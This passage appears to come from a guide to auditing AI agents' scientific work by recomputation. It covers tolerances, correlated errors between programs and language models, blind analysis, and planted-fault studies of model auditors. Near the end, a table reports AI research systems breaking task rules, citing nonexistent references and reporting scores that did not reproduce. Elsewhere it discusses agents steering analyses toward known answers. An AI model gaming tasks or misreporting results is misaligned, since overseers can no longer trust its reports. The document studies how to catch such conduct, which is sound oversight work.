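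The reviewers attributed eight of the nine wrong failures to task design, which covers unclear instructions, tests that contradict the instructions and tolerances that are too strict. The ninth was a grading error. In one trial, according to their notes, text-recognition software dropped the minus sign from a correctly printed energy, so the checker missed it. After the team repaired the faulty tasks and repeated or regraded the affected trials, the pass rate was 19.6 per cent, close to the figure the reviewers had reached by hand. They reviewed no other model this closely, so the rate of wrong failures for other models is unknown.

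Both teams tested their checks on work that should pass. Hu and colleagues required every corrected reference solution to pass its own tests before release. This was not a trivial requirement, since users of the original benchmark had reported reference solutions that failed. You and colleagues gave their grading agent the physicists' own papers for 33 tasks, and the papers scored 96.2 per cent on average. An auditor can do the same with little effort by running the whole comparison on an analysis that specialists already accept. If that analysis fails, the fault is probably in the check.

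### Setting a tolerance

Many programs decide whether two decimal numbers match with the rule

|a − b| ≤ atol + rtol·|b|

where a is the result under test and b is the reference. The relative tolerance, rtol, allows a difference in proportion to the reference. The absolute tolerance, atol, allows a fixed amount on top. Without it, a reference of exactly zero would leave no room for rounding, and a result of 10⁻¹⁷ would fail.

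The fixed amount can be larger than the numbers being compared. NumPy, Python's standard numerical library, sets rtol to 10⁻⁵ and atol to 10⁻⁸ by default in this comparison, so the absolute term is larger than the relative one whenever the reference is below 0.001. Suppose the correct value is 2 × 10⁻¹² and the agent reports 2 × 10⁻⁹, which is a thousand times too large. The difference is about 2 × 10⁻⁹, well under 10⁻⁸, so the result passes. A report of zero would also pass. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, re-execution missed four planted faults for this reason.

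Whether two values match even depends on their units. The two values here match as lengths in metres, but if the auditor converts them to picometres, they become 2 and 2,000 and no longer match under the same rule and settings. The auditor can avoid this by setting atol by hand to a size that would be negligible for the quantity in question, or to zero if the reference can't be close to zero.

A single tolerance rarely suits every number in a report. Bosoni and colleagues get three quantities from each energy curve: the equilibrium volume, the stiffness of the crystal, and how quickly the stiffness changes under pressure. Small numerical errors in the energies barely move the volume, but they disturb the stiffness more and the third quantity much more. The team measured this sensitivity and set the weights accordingly:

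ν = 100 × √[(d₁)² + (d₂/20)² + (d₃/400)²]

Here d₁, d₂ and d₃ are the relative differences in the three quantities. The team treats a ν of up to about 0.1 as excellent agreement. If only one quantity differs, this allows a difference of 0.1 per cent in the volume, 2 per cent in the stiffness or 40 per cent in the third quantity. An auditor who used the same limit for all three would reject many sound calculations if it were 0.1 per cent and accept almost anything if it were 40 per cent. By this measure and a second one based on the shape of the curves, the two reference programs were in excellent agreement on 883 of the 960 crystals, and only four crystals fell outside the looser limits for good agreement.

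These limits suit a comparison of programs, where any difference is of interest. An audit of a finding may not need such tight limits. If an agent claims that one alloy is twice as stiff as another, a 2 per cent error in either value does not undermine the claim. In both cases the auditor should set the tolerance before seeing the agent's number, because afterwards it is easy to justify a limit that gives the expected verdict.

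### Why results from the same data should agree closely

Overlapping error bars are much too generous a definition of a match for an audit, even though statistical results usually come with an error bar. If the agent reports an average of 0.50 with a standard error of 0.02, and the auditor's recomputation gives 0.52 with the same standard error, the error bars overlap and the two results would count as a match despite the gap.

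But a standard error describes how far a result would typically move if somebody collected a new sample. The agent and the auditor used the same sample. If it happens to contain unusually high values, both averages go up together, and this shared error cancels when the auditor subtracts one from the other. The variance of the difference is

σ_d² = σ_a² + σ_b² − 2ρσ_aσ_b

where σ_a and σ_b are the two standard errors and ρ is the correlation between the results, which is 0 if they vary independently and 1 if they rise and fall in perfect step. For two independent samples, ρ is 0 and σ_d is √(0.0004 + 0.0004), or 0.028. The gap of 0.02 is then only 0.7 standard deviations. For two similar calculations on one sample, ρ might be 0.95. Then σ_d² is 0.0008 − 0.00076 = 0.00004, so σ_d is 0.0063 and the same gap is 3.2 standard deviations. Chance would produce a gap that large only about once or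 twice in a thousand audits.

The auditor rarely knows ρ but can estimate σ_d without it. One way is the *bootstrap*, in which the auditor draws records at random from the original file, allowing repeats, until the new set is as long as the original. The auditor then runs both calculations on the new set and notes the difference. After a thousand repetitions, the spread of those differences is an estimate of σ_d. This requires a working copy of the agent's code as well as the auditor's.

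A gap of 3.2 standard deviations means that chance alone doesn't explain the difference between the two calculations, but the agent didn't necessarily make a mistake. One calculation might have used a mean and the other a median, or they might have treated missing values differently, and both choices could be defensible. If both are supposed to apply exactly the same rule to the same records, as with the leap years, there is no sampling error, so any difference larger than rounding error needs an explanation.

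### Noise and inconclusive audits

The cancellation fails when the auditor generates new data. If the agent's result came from a simulation with random numbers and the auditor reruns it with different ones, each run has its own random error. For example, if a correct result shows that 30 per cent of 150 simulated events have some property, the standard error of that share is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 150), or 0.037, and the difference between two such runs has a standard deviation of 0.053. An auditor who sets the tolerance at 0.02 will flag this correct result about 70 per cent of the time.

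The noise shrinks only with the square root of the number of events, so each run would need 4,200 events to make 0.02 equal to two standard deviations of the difference. Reusing the agent's random numbers would remove the noise with less computation, but the audit would then be close to re-execution. It also works only if the second program draws its numbers in the same order, the requirement that made correct helium simulations fail in SciCode.

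Hu and colleagues replaced that test with a statistical one. A simulation passes if its average energy is within 0.05 hartree of helium's known lowest energy, about −2.90 hartree. (A hartree, the unit of energy chemists use for atoms, is about 27 electronvolts.) The new limit allows for noise, but a program with a consistent error of 1 per cent would also pass.

Checking many numbers also causes false alarms. At a limit of two standard deviations, a sound result fails about one time in 22, so an auditor who checks 20 independent numbers in a flawless report has a 61 per cent chance of at least one mismatch.

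An audit can also be inconclusive when there is too little data, as with Eulig's early-photon fraction at 25 metres. A lack of statistical significance doesn't make such a case a match, because a tiny sample makes almost every difference insignificant, including one caused by a serious error.

The auditor can avoid this by looking at the whole range of differences consistent with the data, usually a 95 per cent confidence interval. Suppose the tolerance is 0.02. If the interval for the difference runs from 0.001 to 0.009, every plausible value is within the tolerance and the results match. If it runs from 0.04 to 0.06, they don't match. If it runs from −0.02 to 0.04, the audit is inconclusive, even though the midpoint is only 0.01. The auditor then needs more events or a more sensitive observable, and should report the claim as unchecked if neither is available.

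### What to do on a mismatch

A mismatch means that at least one of the analysis, the reference and the comparison is wrong. It makes sense to check the comparison first, since that takes minutes. The auditor confirms that both numbers have the same units and sign convention, that they describe the same quantity over the same records, and that the tolerance is larger than the noise. For a published or stored reference, the settings and software versions must also match.

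For a reference, the auditor can run the second calculation on a case with an exact or manufactured solution, or look for another established program or publication. If two independently produced references agree with each other but not with the agent, the error is most likely in the agent's analysis. The auditor can then compare intermediate results, such as the number of records left after each filter, to find the first step where the calculations differ.

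Re-examining the reference only after a mismatch risks bias. The auditor will gradually remove errors in the reference that cause sound analyses to fail, but will never find those that let faulty ones pass. Also checking the reference for a random sample of matches would expose some of these missed errors.

Changing a reference needs as much care as choosing it. Hu and colleagues recorded each correction with its reason, and a second expert had to reproduce the defect and try to refute the fix. They overturned and redid any fixes the second expert couldn't confirm. In one problem, correcting the symmetry of a reference answer led them to audit the problem again and redesign the tests for six later subproblems.

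## Keeping the second calculation independent

The auditor will miss an error in the agent's calculation if their own calculation contains the same error, because the two results will match. The results can also match because the auditor knew what number to expect and kept adjusting the work until it appeared.

### Degrees of independence

An auditor can redo the leap-year count in several ways, which share less and less with the agent's analysis:

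| Second calculation | What it can expose | What survives it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own code again | A number in the report that the code never produced | Every bug in the code |
| New code from the same instructions | A coding slip, such as a loop that skips the last record | A mistake in the instructions, or a misreading that both programmers share |
| A different method on the same data | A wrong rule or formula, such as the missing exception for 1900 | Errors in the records |
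| A different method on different data | A mislabelled record | A wrong assumption behind both analyses |

Suppose the instructions themselves had been to treat every year divisible by 4 as a leap year. A second programmer who follows them will also get 50. An auditor who ignores them and has calendar software count the days in each year will get 49. To catch a mistyped year, the auditor would need another source of records, such as a second station. A mismatch would then be harder to interpret, because two stations' files can differ without either being wrong.

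Using new data does not remove shared assumptions. The count of 49 assumes the modern calendar, but Russia used an older one until 1918, in which 1900 was a leap year. If a Russian station dated its records by the older calendar, the agent's count of 50 is correct, and an auditor who doesn't check which calendar applies will wrongly reject it.

Eulig's companion check belongs in the third row, since a fault in the simulator would have affected both calculations.

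### The arithmetic of shared error

Let p be the chance that the agent's result is wrong and q the chance that the auditor's is. If the errors have nothing to do with each other, both are wrong with probability pq. In general,

P(both wrong) = pq + φ√(p(1−p)q(1−q))

where φ is the correlation between the errors. It is 0 if they are unrelated and, when p and q are equal, 1 if they always occur together. With p = q = 0.1:

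| φ | Both wrong | Chance that the auditor is wrong when the agent is |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 32.5% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% |

For an error to pass, both results must also have the same wrong value. Unrelated bugs rarely produce the same number to three digits, so the auditor would usually still see a mismatch. But two people who both forget the exception for 1900 will both get 50. On a yes-or-no question, any two wrong answers match. With the same error rates, a match then lowers the chance that the agent is wrong from 10 per cent to 1.2 per cent if φ is 0, but only to 6 per cent if φ is 0.5.

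Auditors seldom know φ, but they can limit its effect by making their own calculation accurate. The two calculations can't both be wrong more often than the more accurate one is wrong, so if q is 0.01, the agent and the auditor are both wrong at most 1 per cent of the time, whatever the correlation. Recomputing an established observable is often simple enough to do with a low error rate, especially if the auditor has tested the script on cases with known answers.

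### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Software engineers encountered shared errors when they tried to make programs reliable by writing each one several times. In *N-version programming*, separate teams write the same program from one specification, every version runs on the same input, and the system uses the majority answer. With two versions, this becomes a check much like recomputation. The Airbus A310 compared the outputs of two programs that controlled its slats and flaps, and disconnected the system if the outputs differed by more than a threshold. Some engineers also proposed testing software by treating any output on which two versions agreed as correct.

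The expected gain in reliability depended on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random test cases to enter the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared each version's 241 true-or-false outputs with those of a 28th program, which had already been tested on several million cases.

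Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of the inputs, including six that never failed. If the programs had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. Instead, two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those, eight programs failed.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not when the program rounds. More than one programmer tested whether three points lie on a line by checking for only one of the two possible angles, 0 and 180 degrees. In the preliminary analysis, every shared fault occurred in programs from both universities, so copying between classmates can't explain them.

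Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students rejected the result. They blamed casual classroom programming, too little testing and too small a program. They also cited their own six-language experiment, in which only one pair of the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults doesn't test whether programs fail on the same inputs. Many of the coincident failures in their experiment came from apparently unrelated faults in different parts of the programs. They also cited a NASA study of 20 programs, developed by a method close to their critics', that had reached the same conclusion. The reply is one party's account, although it quotes the critics at length.

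Mark Joseph, one of the former students, objected that a vote produces a wrong result only if the failing versions make similar errors. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that can't deliver the required output has failed anyway. Joseph's objection matters more for an audit than it did in that dispute, because an auditor needs only a warning, which two different wrong answers provide. Some of the 1,255 coincident failures might therefore have shown up as mismatches in an audit.

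Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence failed for this one application, and said N-version programming might still work with more versions. In a follow-up, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) presented a formal model of why the versions failed together, and said minor changes in how people develop the software seem unlikely to help much.

### Correlated errors between language models

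*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with the original specification, using coding agents instead of students. Agents built on 23 models each wrote the program in Pascal, Python and Rust, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the entry test. Of these, 27 never failed on a million inputs. But two or more programs failed on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

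Most of the failures came from one geometric mistake. The program has to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many agents computed the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. If two points are 2 metres apart and a third is 10 centimetres from their midpoint, a circle with a radius of 1 metre contains all three, but the circle that passes through them has a radius of about 5 metres. When the given radius is 2 metres, the faulty programs report that the points don't fit.

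Switching languages gave little protection. Of 146 pairs of failing programs written in different languages, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs (φ = 1). Voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, and the worst group failed 419 times. Voting can correct a mistake made by one program, but not one shared by two of the three.

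In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) examined how varying the model and the prompt affects voting among three programs. They used 224 programming problems and twelve models, several of them small or a few years old. Voting achieved 44 per cent of the gain expected from independent failures when the programs came from at least two models, and 27 per cent when all three came from the same model. Varying the prompt made almost no difference (44 per cent against 41). An auditor who wants a second calculation from a language model should therefore use a different model, not just reword the prompt.

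A different model can still share many of the first one's errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation (φ) of 0.39 between nine models that judged the same items. By a common formula, a panel of n judges is equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)φ) independent votes, or only 2.2 here. In *SynthAVE* (2026), where models checked product labels, the correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies, about the same as the 0.40 between Google's Gemini models, but only 0.07 between leading models and open-weight models.

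A weaker model's own errors can cancel the advantage suggested by that last figure. Suppose the agent is wrong 10 per cent of the time. If the second model is a leading one that is also wrong 10 per cent of the time, with a φ of 0.42, both are wrong in 4.8 per cent of audits. If it is a weaker model that is wrong 30 per cent of the time, with a φ of 0.07, both are wrong in 4.0 per cent, which is only slightly better. In 26 per cent of audits, the weaker model would also be wrong when the agent was right, compared with 5 per cent for the leading model.

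When two models both get a question wrong, they tend to choose the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. Pairs of models that were both wrong agreed 60 per cent of the time, whereas random choice among the three wrong options would give 33 per cent. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports 87 per cent agreement when both models were wrong. In that study, a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent, although at least one model had the right answer to 98.4 per cent of the questions.

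Some of these apparent shared errors may come from wrong answer keys. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), a small exploratory study, mentions a question where the key is B but all four models answered D. If that key is wrong, four correct answers were counted as a shared error. Multiple-choice questions also offer only a few ways to be wrong, so the rates of identical wrong answers probably overstate how often models would compute the same wrong number. The programming studies are closer to an audit than the multiple-choice tests are.

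Some auditing systems require the auditor to come from a different company than the model that did the work. The system in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* won't run if both models come from the same company, unless the user leaves the first model's company undeclared. In a test of that rule, a stronger model from the same company as the model that wrote the code caught 26 percentage points fewer of the faulty programs than the outside model did over eight readings. But it also flagged correct code less often and ran with different sampling settings, and it caught more than the outside model under a looser definition of a flag. The test therefore doesn't show whether changing companies helps. Several models can also miss the same error, as three did in the case where a physicist found the missing terms (under "Checks when the correct observable is unknown").

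### Knowing the answer in advance

An auditor who knows the expected result can lose independence without copying anything. Most analyses involve choices, such as which outliers to drop or how to treat missing values. An auditor who expects 0.50 will look for a bug after getting 0.43 but stop looking after getting 0.50. An agent doing the audit can try five defensible versions of a calculation in minutes. If each version of a faulty calculation has a 10 per cent chance of matching by luck, and the versions vary independently, trying up to five and stopping at the first match raises the chance of a false match to 41 per cent.

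Gao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used instructions and a fixed sequence of steps to guard against this in *Towards AI-Agent-Accelerated Research in High-Energy Physics*. Under human supervision, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex redid a published simulation study for the CEPC, a proposed electron–positron collider. In the simulated events, a Higgs boson decays into two Z bosons, each of which decays into two muons. The analysis uses the muons' directions to calculate I₃, a number that can exceed 2 only if the spins of the Z bosons are entangled.

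The agent developed the analysis on small samples. It was told not to consult the published values of I₃ or use them as targets, and to establish the scale of I₃ from first principles instead of adjusting it to fit a known answer. Before evaluating the full sample of 200,000 events, the team froze the definition of I₃, the rule for pairing the muons, the order of the selection steps, four cut-offs on the mass of the lighter Z boson, the random seeds and the method for estimating uncertainty. They made the formal comparison with the published values only after that, and changed nothing afterwards to improve the match.

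| Minimum mass of the lighter Z boson (GeV) | Published I₃ | Agent's I₃ | Difference | Agent's I₃ without detector effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.823 | 2.774 | −1.7% | 2.691 |
| 10 | 2.913 | 2.873 | −1.4% | 2.776 |
| 20 | 3.092 | 3.033 | −1.9% | 2.932 |
| 30 | 3.048 | 3.090 | +1.4% | 2.921 |

All four values agree to within 2 per cent, which is about one standard deviation of the agent's sample. This is weaker evidence than four separate confirmations would be, because the events that pass each cut-off also pass the lower ones. The last column indicates roughly how sensitive the comparison is. Leaving out the detector simulation would have put the results 4 to 5 per cent below the published values, which the team would probably have noticed, but an error that moved I₃ by 1 per cent could easily have gone unnoticed.

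The agent also took its angular conventions, muon pairing and detector settings from the published study, so a mistake in any of these would affect both results. The exercise is therefore closest to writing new code from the same instructions, although it used newly simulated events.

Gao and colleagues themselves describe the work as "instruction-constrained rather than formally blinded". No technical barrier kept the agent away from the published values. One of its first tasks was to inspect a local copy of a paper, presumably the published study, which prints them. The final sample also reused the 20 batches of events from development, out of 200 in total. Freezing the definitions ruled out adjustments after the formal comparison, but the agent, or the researchers who approved its choices, could have been influenced by the values earlier. Nothing in the paper suggests that this happened,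 and the close agreement can't settle it either way. (How to judge whether an agent looked up an answer instead of computing it belongs under "Recomputation in scientific reproducibility practice".)

In the second half of the study, the agent had no published answer to aim for. It investigated why the simulated detector raises I₃ and found that the largest contribution came from a rule that discards muons with too much other activity around them. The effect had looked large in a development sample of 1,000 events, but it shrank to 0.043 ± 0.019 with frozen definitions and 200,000 events. Freezing the definitions was useful here too, although the team had no reference value for this result.

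Particle physicists use *blind analysis* to make it much harder to steer an analysis toward an expected result. They usually can't hide earlier published values, so they hide their own result. In a search for a new particle, they may hide the events where the particle would appear until the selection rules are final. In a precision measurement, they may shift the result by a secret amount. The Muon g−2 experiment at Fermilab, for example, relied on a clock whose exact frequency only two people outside the team knew. The analysts could compare their results with each other, but they couldn't tell how close they were to earlier measurements or to theory. They learned the frequency in 2021, after finishing their analysis of the first data.

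Hiding the result works well with AI agents, because a model may have seen a published value in training and file permissions can't remove it from the model. Suppose an auditor wants an agent to recompute an average temperature that a paper gives as 11.3 degrees. The auditor adds a secret 2.7 degrees to every record before handing over the file. A correct analysis then gives 14.0, so an agent that remembers 11.3 can't use it to decide when to stop. Once the code is final, the auditor subtracts 2.7 from the result. The shift has to be in the data, because an agent that can read the script could undo a shift applied at the end of it.

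Making every record 2.7 degrees warmer works for an average but not for a count of frosty days, which would change by an unpredictable amount. For a count, the auditor can let the agent develop its code on made-up records and then run the finished code on the real ones. Neither method protects against a shared misunderstanding, because an agent that computes the wrong circle will do so whether or not it has seen the answer.

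## What recomputation catches

Measuring how many faults a check catches requires analyses whose faults are already known, and the easiest way to get them is to plant the faults. A tester collects sound analyses, puts an error into a copy of each, and runs the check on the originals and the copies. The share of faulty copies that the check flags is its *recall*, and the share of sound originals that it flags is its *false-positive rate*. Both rates are needed to judge a check, because one that flags everything has perfect recall.

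### Seventy-four results with planted errors

Zhaohe Dong, an independent researcher, ran a test of this kind for *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* and registered the design before making any model calls. The test used 74 short programs that a language model had written for SciCode problems and that had passed the scientists' own tests. Dong packaged each program with its input, a log of the run, a results file, and a one-paragraph report that cited a source for every number.

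A faulty copy was then made of each package. In 49 copies, the files contradicted one another, for example because two digits were swapped in the report or a number came from a different test case. In the other 25, a number was wrong by a factor of 1,000 or by 5 per cent, and the same wrong number appeared in the log, the results file and the report.

Each package went through three checks. The provenance check used code to compare each number in the report with its cited source. The model auditor, GPT-5.6 Terra, read each package four times, and Dong counted a package as flagged if it found a serious fault in any reading. The re-execution check reran the program and compared its output with the report.

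| Check | Contradictory files flagged (of 49) | Consistent errors flagged (of 25) | Clean packages flagged (of 74) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance check | 49 | 0 | 0 |
| Model auditor | 49 | 23 | 12 |
| Re-execution | at least 45 | at least 21 | 0 |

Re-execution missed only the four faults in near-zero outputs mentioned under "Setting a tolerance". Two of those outputs were zero apart from rounding error, so the planted fault made almost no difference to them. The zero in the last column is by design, because Dong admitted only clean packages whose programs reproduced the reported value. The model auditor's 49 is also less impressive than it looks, because its prompt included the provenance check's findings.

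Its 23 consistent errors are more interesting because the provenance check missed them. The auditor usually worked out the result from the code. In one case, the report gave 1,000 for a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and the auditor calculated it as 1. But in two of the 23 cases, the auditor's own calculation was wrong, so it flagged a faulty package for the wrong reason.

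Eight of the 12 supposedly clean packages that the auditor flagged did contain errors. Some reports named a file as the source of the program's inputs, when the benchmark had supplied them inside the program call. Others labelled a result as unitless although the documentation gave a unit. The remaining four flags were false alarms. In three the auditor had miscalculated, and in one it reported a syntax error that didn't exist. A tester who counted the flags without reading them would have reported 12 false alarms instead of four.

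An AI agent designed and ran the study under Dong's direction, and models alone judged which findings were sound. The packages were also tiny, with at most ten output numbers each, so a model could work out the result by hand, which it couldn't do for the output of a large simulation.

The study's most important limit for judging recomputation is that all 74 programs had passed their tests and none was deliberately faulty. The study therefore shows what rerunning the code adds beyond comparing files, but not what an independent calculation adds beyond rerunning the code.

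### Why consistent errors pass a provenance check

A provenance check only compares the agent's files with each other, so it won't detect a wrong number that appears in all of them. Rerunning the code or recomputing the result provides a number from outside the files to compare against.

The leap-year count shows how far each check gets. The agent's code returns 50 and the correct count is 49. Suppose that the agent's files contain one of these combinations:

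| Log | Report | Provenance check | Re-execution (gives 50) | Recomputation (gives 49) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 55 | Flags it | Flags it | Flags it |
| 55 | 55 | Passes it | Flags it | Flags it |
| 50 | 50 | Passes it | Passes it | Flags it |

The first two rows correspond to Dong's two groups of faults. The third is an honest report of a faulty analysis.

None of the three checks looks for faults in the data. Dong tested ways to find them separately, using 280 small tables of physical measurements, half of which contained a planted fault such as mixed units or duplicated rows. A program that tested each table against its documentation flagged 92 of the 140 faulty tables and no clean ones. The model auditor flagged 65 faulty tables and 4 clean ones, and the two together caught 112 faulty tables. The auditor found some faults that the program had no rule for. In one table, Dong had converted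 a value to another unit, and the auditor flagged it because three atoms whose radii span 135 picometres can't have an average radius of 1.6 picometres. But the auditor missed every table with duplicated rows or a shuffled column, faults that a reader can find only by comparing many rows.

### Recomputing 111 published papers

Huang tested recomputation on 111 papers that nobody had tampered with. All were published between 2010 and 2024 and based mainly on Quantum ESPRESSO, an open-source program for density functional theory. For each paper, a fresh agent running Claude Opus 4.6 redid the calculations, with a soft limit of two to four hours.

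Of 571 numerical claims, the agents' results were within 5 per cent of the published value for 75.8 per cent, and within 10 per cent for 83.2 per cent. The median difference was 0.9 per cent. The agents decided which claims were feasible, and Huang left the others out of the grading, so these rates don't describe the papers as a whole. A mismatch also doesn't show that a paper is wrong, since the agent could have made the mistake.

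Huang's instructions asked only for a reproduction, but the agents also raised 88 substantive criticisms of 47 of the papers. Three arose while the agent was reading, 22 while it was working out why a calculation had failed, 49 from comparing a successful calculation with the paper, and 14 from a second calculation that confirmed a suspicion. By this count, 85 of the 88 (96.6 per cent) arose only after the agent had calculated something.

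In one of the three exceptions, a paper gave the energy that binds a phosgene molecule to a carbon nanotube as 142 rydbergs, or about 1,900 electronvolts. Typical values for a molecule on a surface are between 0.001 and 0.1 rydberg, so a reader could catch the error without recomputing anything.

The 96.6 per cent depends on Huang's own coding of the criticisms, which used a keyword program and a hand check of a sample. Problems that an agent suspected while reading and then confirmed with a calculation were counted as discovered by calculation. When language models recoded all 88 criticisms without seeing the original labels, they assigned 25 to the reading stage, which lowers the share to 71.6 per cent. Their agreement with Huang's coding was only slightly better than chance (κ = 0.16, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

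Even the lower figure doesn't show that a careful reader would have missed the other 63. The agents weren't told to criticise anything as they read, and, as Huang notes, reviewers had already removed many of the mistakes that can be found by reading before the papers were published. Huang claims only that the criticisms came after calculations, not that the calculations were necessary. A direct test would be to give the same papers to a second group of agents and ask them for criticism without letting them calculate.

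The criticisms also vary in seriousness. Huang classes 21 of them as errors in the paper, while others concern a missing correction or a known weakness of the method. They differ between runs too. Agents on two separate machines worked through the same 12 papers and raised overlapping kinds of substantive criticism on only five.

### The tungsten disulfide case

One criticism concerned a single layer of tungsten disulfide, a semiconductor. An electron's spin interacts with its motion near an atomic nucleus, which splits some energy levels in two. The resulting gap is called the *spin–orbit splitting*. In a 2016 paper, Reyes-Retana and Cervantes-Sodi calculated it as 571 millielectronvolts (meV) at the top of the valence band, the highest band of filled electron states. Huang's agent got 429 meV, about 25 per cent less.

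The paper also covered molybdenum disulfide, a similar material with a lighter metal, and the agent's result for it was within 2 per cent of the published one. If the agent had made a general mistake in how it handled spin, that result would probably have been off too. The disagreement therefore seemed specific to tungsten, although either calculation for tungsten could still have been wrong.

Experimental evidence suggests that the error is in the paper. Measured values are between 400 and 410 meV, so the agent's result of 429 meV is 5 to 7 per cent too high, while the published one is about 40 per cent too high. Huang supplied the measurements afterwards, so they couldn't have influenced the agent's result.

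In its notes, the agent blamed the paper's tungsten pseudopotential. A *pseudopotential* is a simplified stand-in for an atom's nucleus and inner electrons. The explanation is plausible because spin–orbit effects are strongest near a heavy nucleus, the region the pseudopotential replaces. Repeating the agent's calculation with the paper's pseudopotential would test the explanation, and should give about 571 meV if the agent is right.

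Rerunning the paper's original input files would presumably have given 571 meV again. The agent found the discrepancy because it independently chose a different pseudopotential, and the paper's calculation appears to have gone wrong at that step.

### Checking by reading alone

Most automated reviewers read a paper without recalculating anything. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced SPOT, a benchmark for such reviewers that contains 91 errors from 83 published papers. The papers' authors had acknowledged all of the errors, and each was serious enough to require a correction or retraction. OpenAI's o3, the best of ten models, found 21.1 per cent of them. Only 6.1 per cent of the errors it reported were among those 91.

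*Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) reports results from newer models on part of the benchmark, 29 errors in equations and proofs from 26 mathematics and computer science papers. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2 per cent of them in a single pass, and a Google tool built on the same model found 89.7 per cent. The paper compares these figures with o3's earlier score of 21.1 per cent, but that score covers all 91 errors in the benchmark, including duplicated images, where o3 found none. On equations and proofs from all fields, o3 found 62.6 per cent in four attempts. Part of the apparent improvement therefore comes from which errors were included.

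Huang compares the 96.6 per cent with SPOT's 21 per cent, but SPOT's figure is the share of known errors that a model found, while Huang's is the share of an agent's criticisms that followed a calculation. Nobody knows how many errors Huang's 111 papers contain. Son and colleagues also excluded from SPOT every error that a reader could detect only with outside data or code, which removed many of the errors for which recomputation would be most useful. No study described here compared reading alone with calculation on the same faulty papers.

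### Planted errors and natural ones

Recall measured on planted errors may not carry over to the mistakes agents make on their own. If most of the planted errors are obvious, almost any check will score well. Suppose a file has 200 records and the correct count of leap years is 49. Anyone who knows the file's size will notice if a tester changes the count to 500, but finding a change to 50 takes a calculation.

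In *Toward Evaluation Frameworks for Multi-Agent Scientific AI Systems*, Abram (2026) similarly argues that a reviewer may catch a flipped sign in a physics paper through simple algebra, without understanding the physics. Abram recommends planting errors that leave the algebra consistent but the physics wrong, such as a formula applied outside the conditions it was made for. Someone then has to confirm that each planted change is an error and not an acceptable alternative. In *SciReview*, a benchmark for automated reviewers, domain experts plant the errors and write down why each one is wrong.

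The wording of the task also matters. A reviewer who knows that a paper contains an error can keep searching until they find it, but one who is asked whether the paper is correct has to decide when to stop. Abram considers the second task much harder and closer to real reviewing. A reviewer who finds a genuine mistake that the tester didn't plant will also usually be marked wrong. Eight of the packages that Dong had built as clean, for example, were defective.

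Another of Dong's experiments suggests that a model auditor can catch planted faults much more often than natural ones. The auditor read ordinary Python programs eight times each. It flagged 90 of 92 programs with planted faults, but only 33 of 110 with faults made unintentionally by the model that wrote them. The comparison exaggerates the gap because the natural faults had already gone undetected by one set of tests, which removed the easy ones, and the two groups came from different programming problems.

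Detection rates also vary between sets of planted errors. In *FLAWS* (2025), language models inserted errors that undermine a paper's main claims, and GPT-5 found 39.1 per cent of the 713 errors when allowed ten guesses per paper. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 caught 59 of 100 planted errors, while the newer Opus 4.8 caught 52 with extended thinking. Together, the general-purpose models caught 91, so one model often caught errors that another missed.

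Natural errors avoid these problems, but a benchmark can include only the ones somebody has found. If readers found most of them, the benchmark will favour errors that are visible to readers, which makes it a poor test of what recalculating the results adds.

### Auditing papers written by AI systems

Google's *ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) audited AI-written papers for faults that the systems had produced by themselves. Its standard, *Chain-of-Evidence*, is that every claim should lead back through recorded steps to a source. Five AI research systems, all using Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote 15 papers each, three on each of five computing problems such as how to move data cheaply between cloud providers.

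The audit has four parts. The first reruns the submitted program under the official scoring code and compares the score with the one in the paper. The second looks for programs that break the rules of the task. The third looks up every reference in scholarly databases. The fourth uses language models to check whether the method in the paper matches the code.

| System | Scores confirmed | Papers with broken task rules | References that don't exist | Papers whose method matches the code |
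|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist-v2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

The scores cover only 12 papers per system because one problem is scored on speed, which depends on the computer. For the other problems, the tolerance was 1 per cent or three standard deviations of the scoring noise, whichever was larger.

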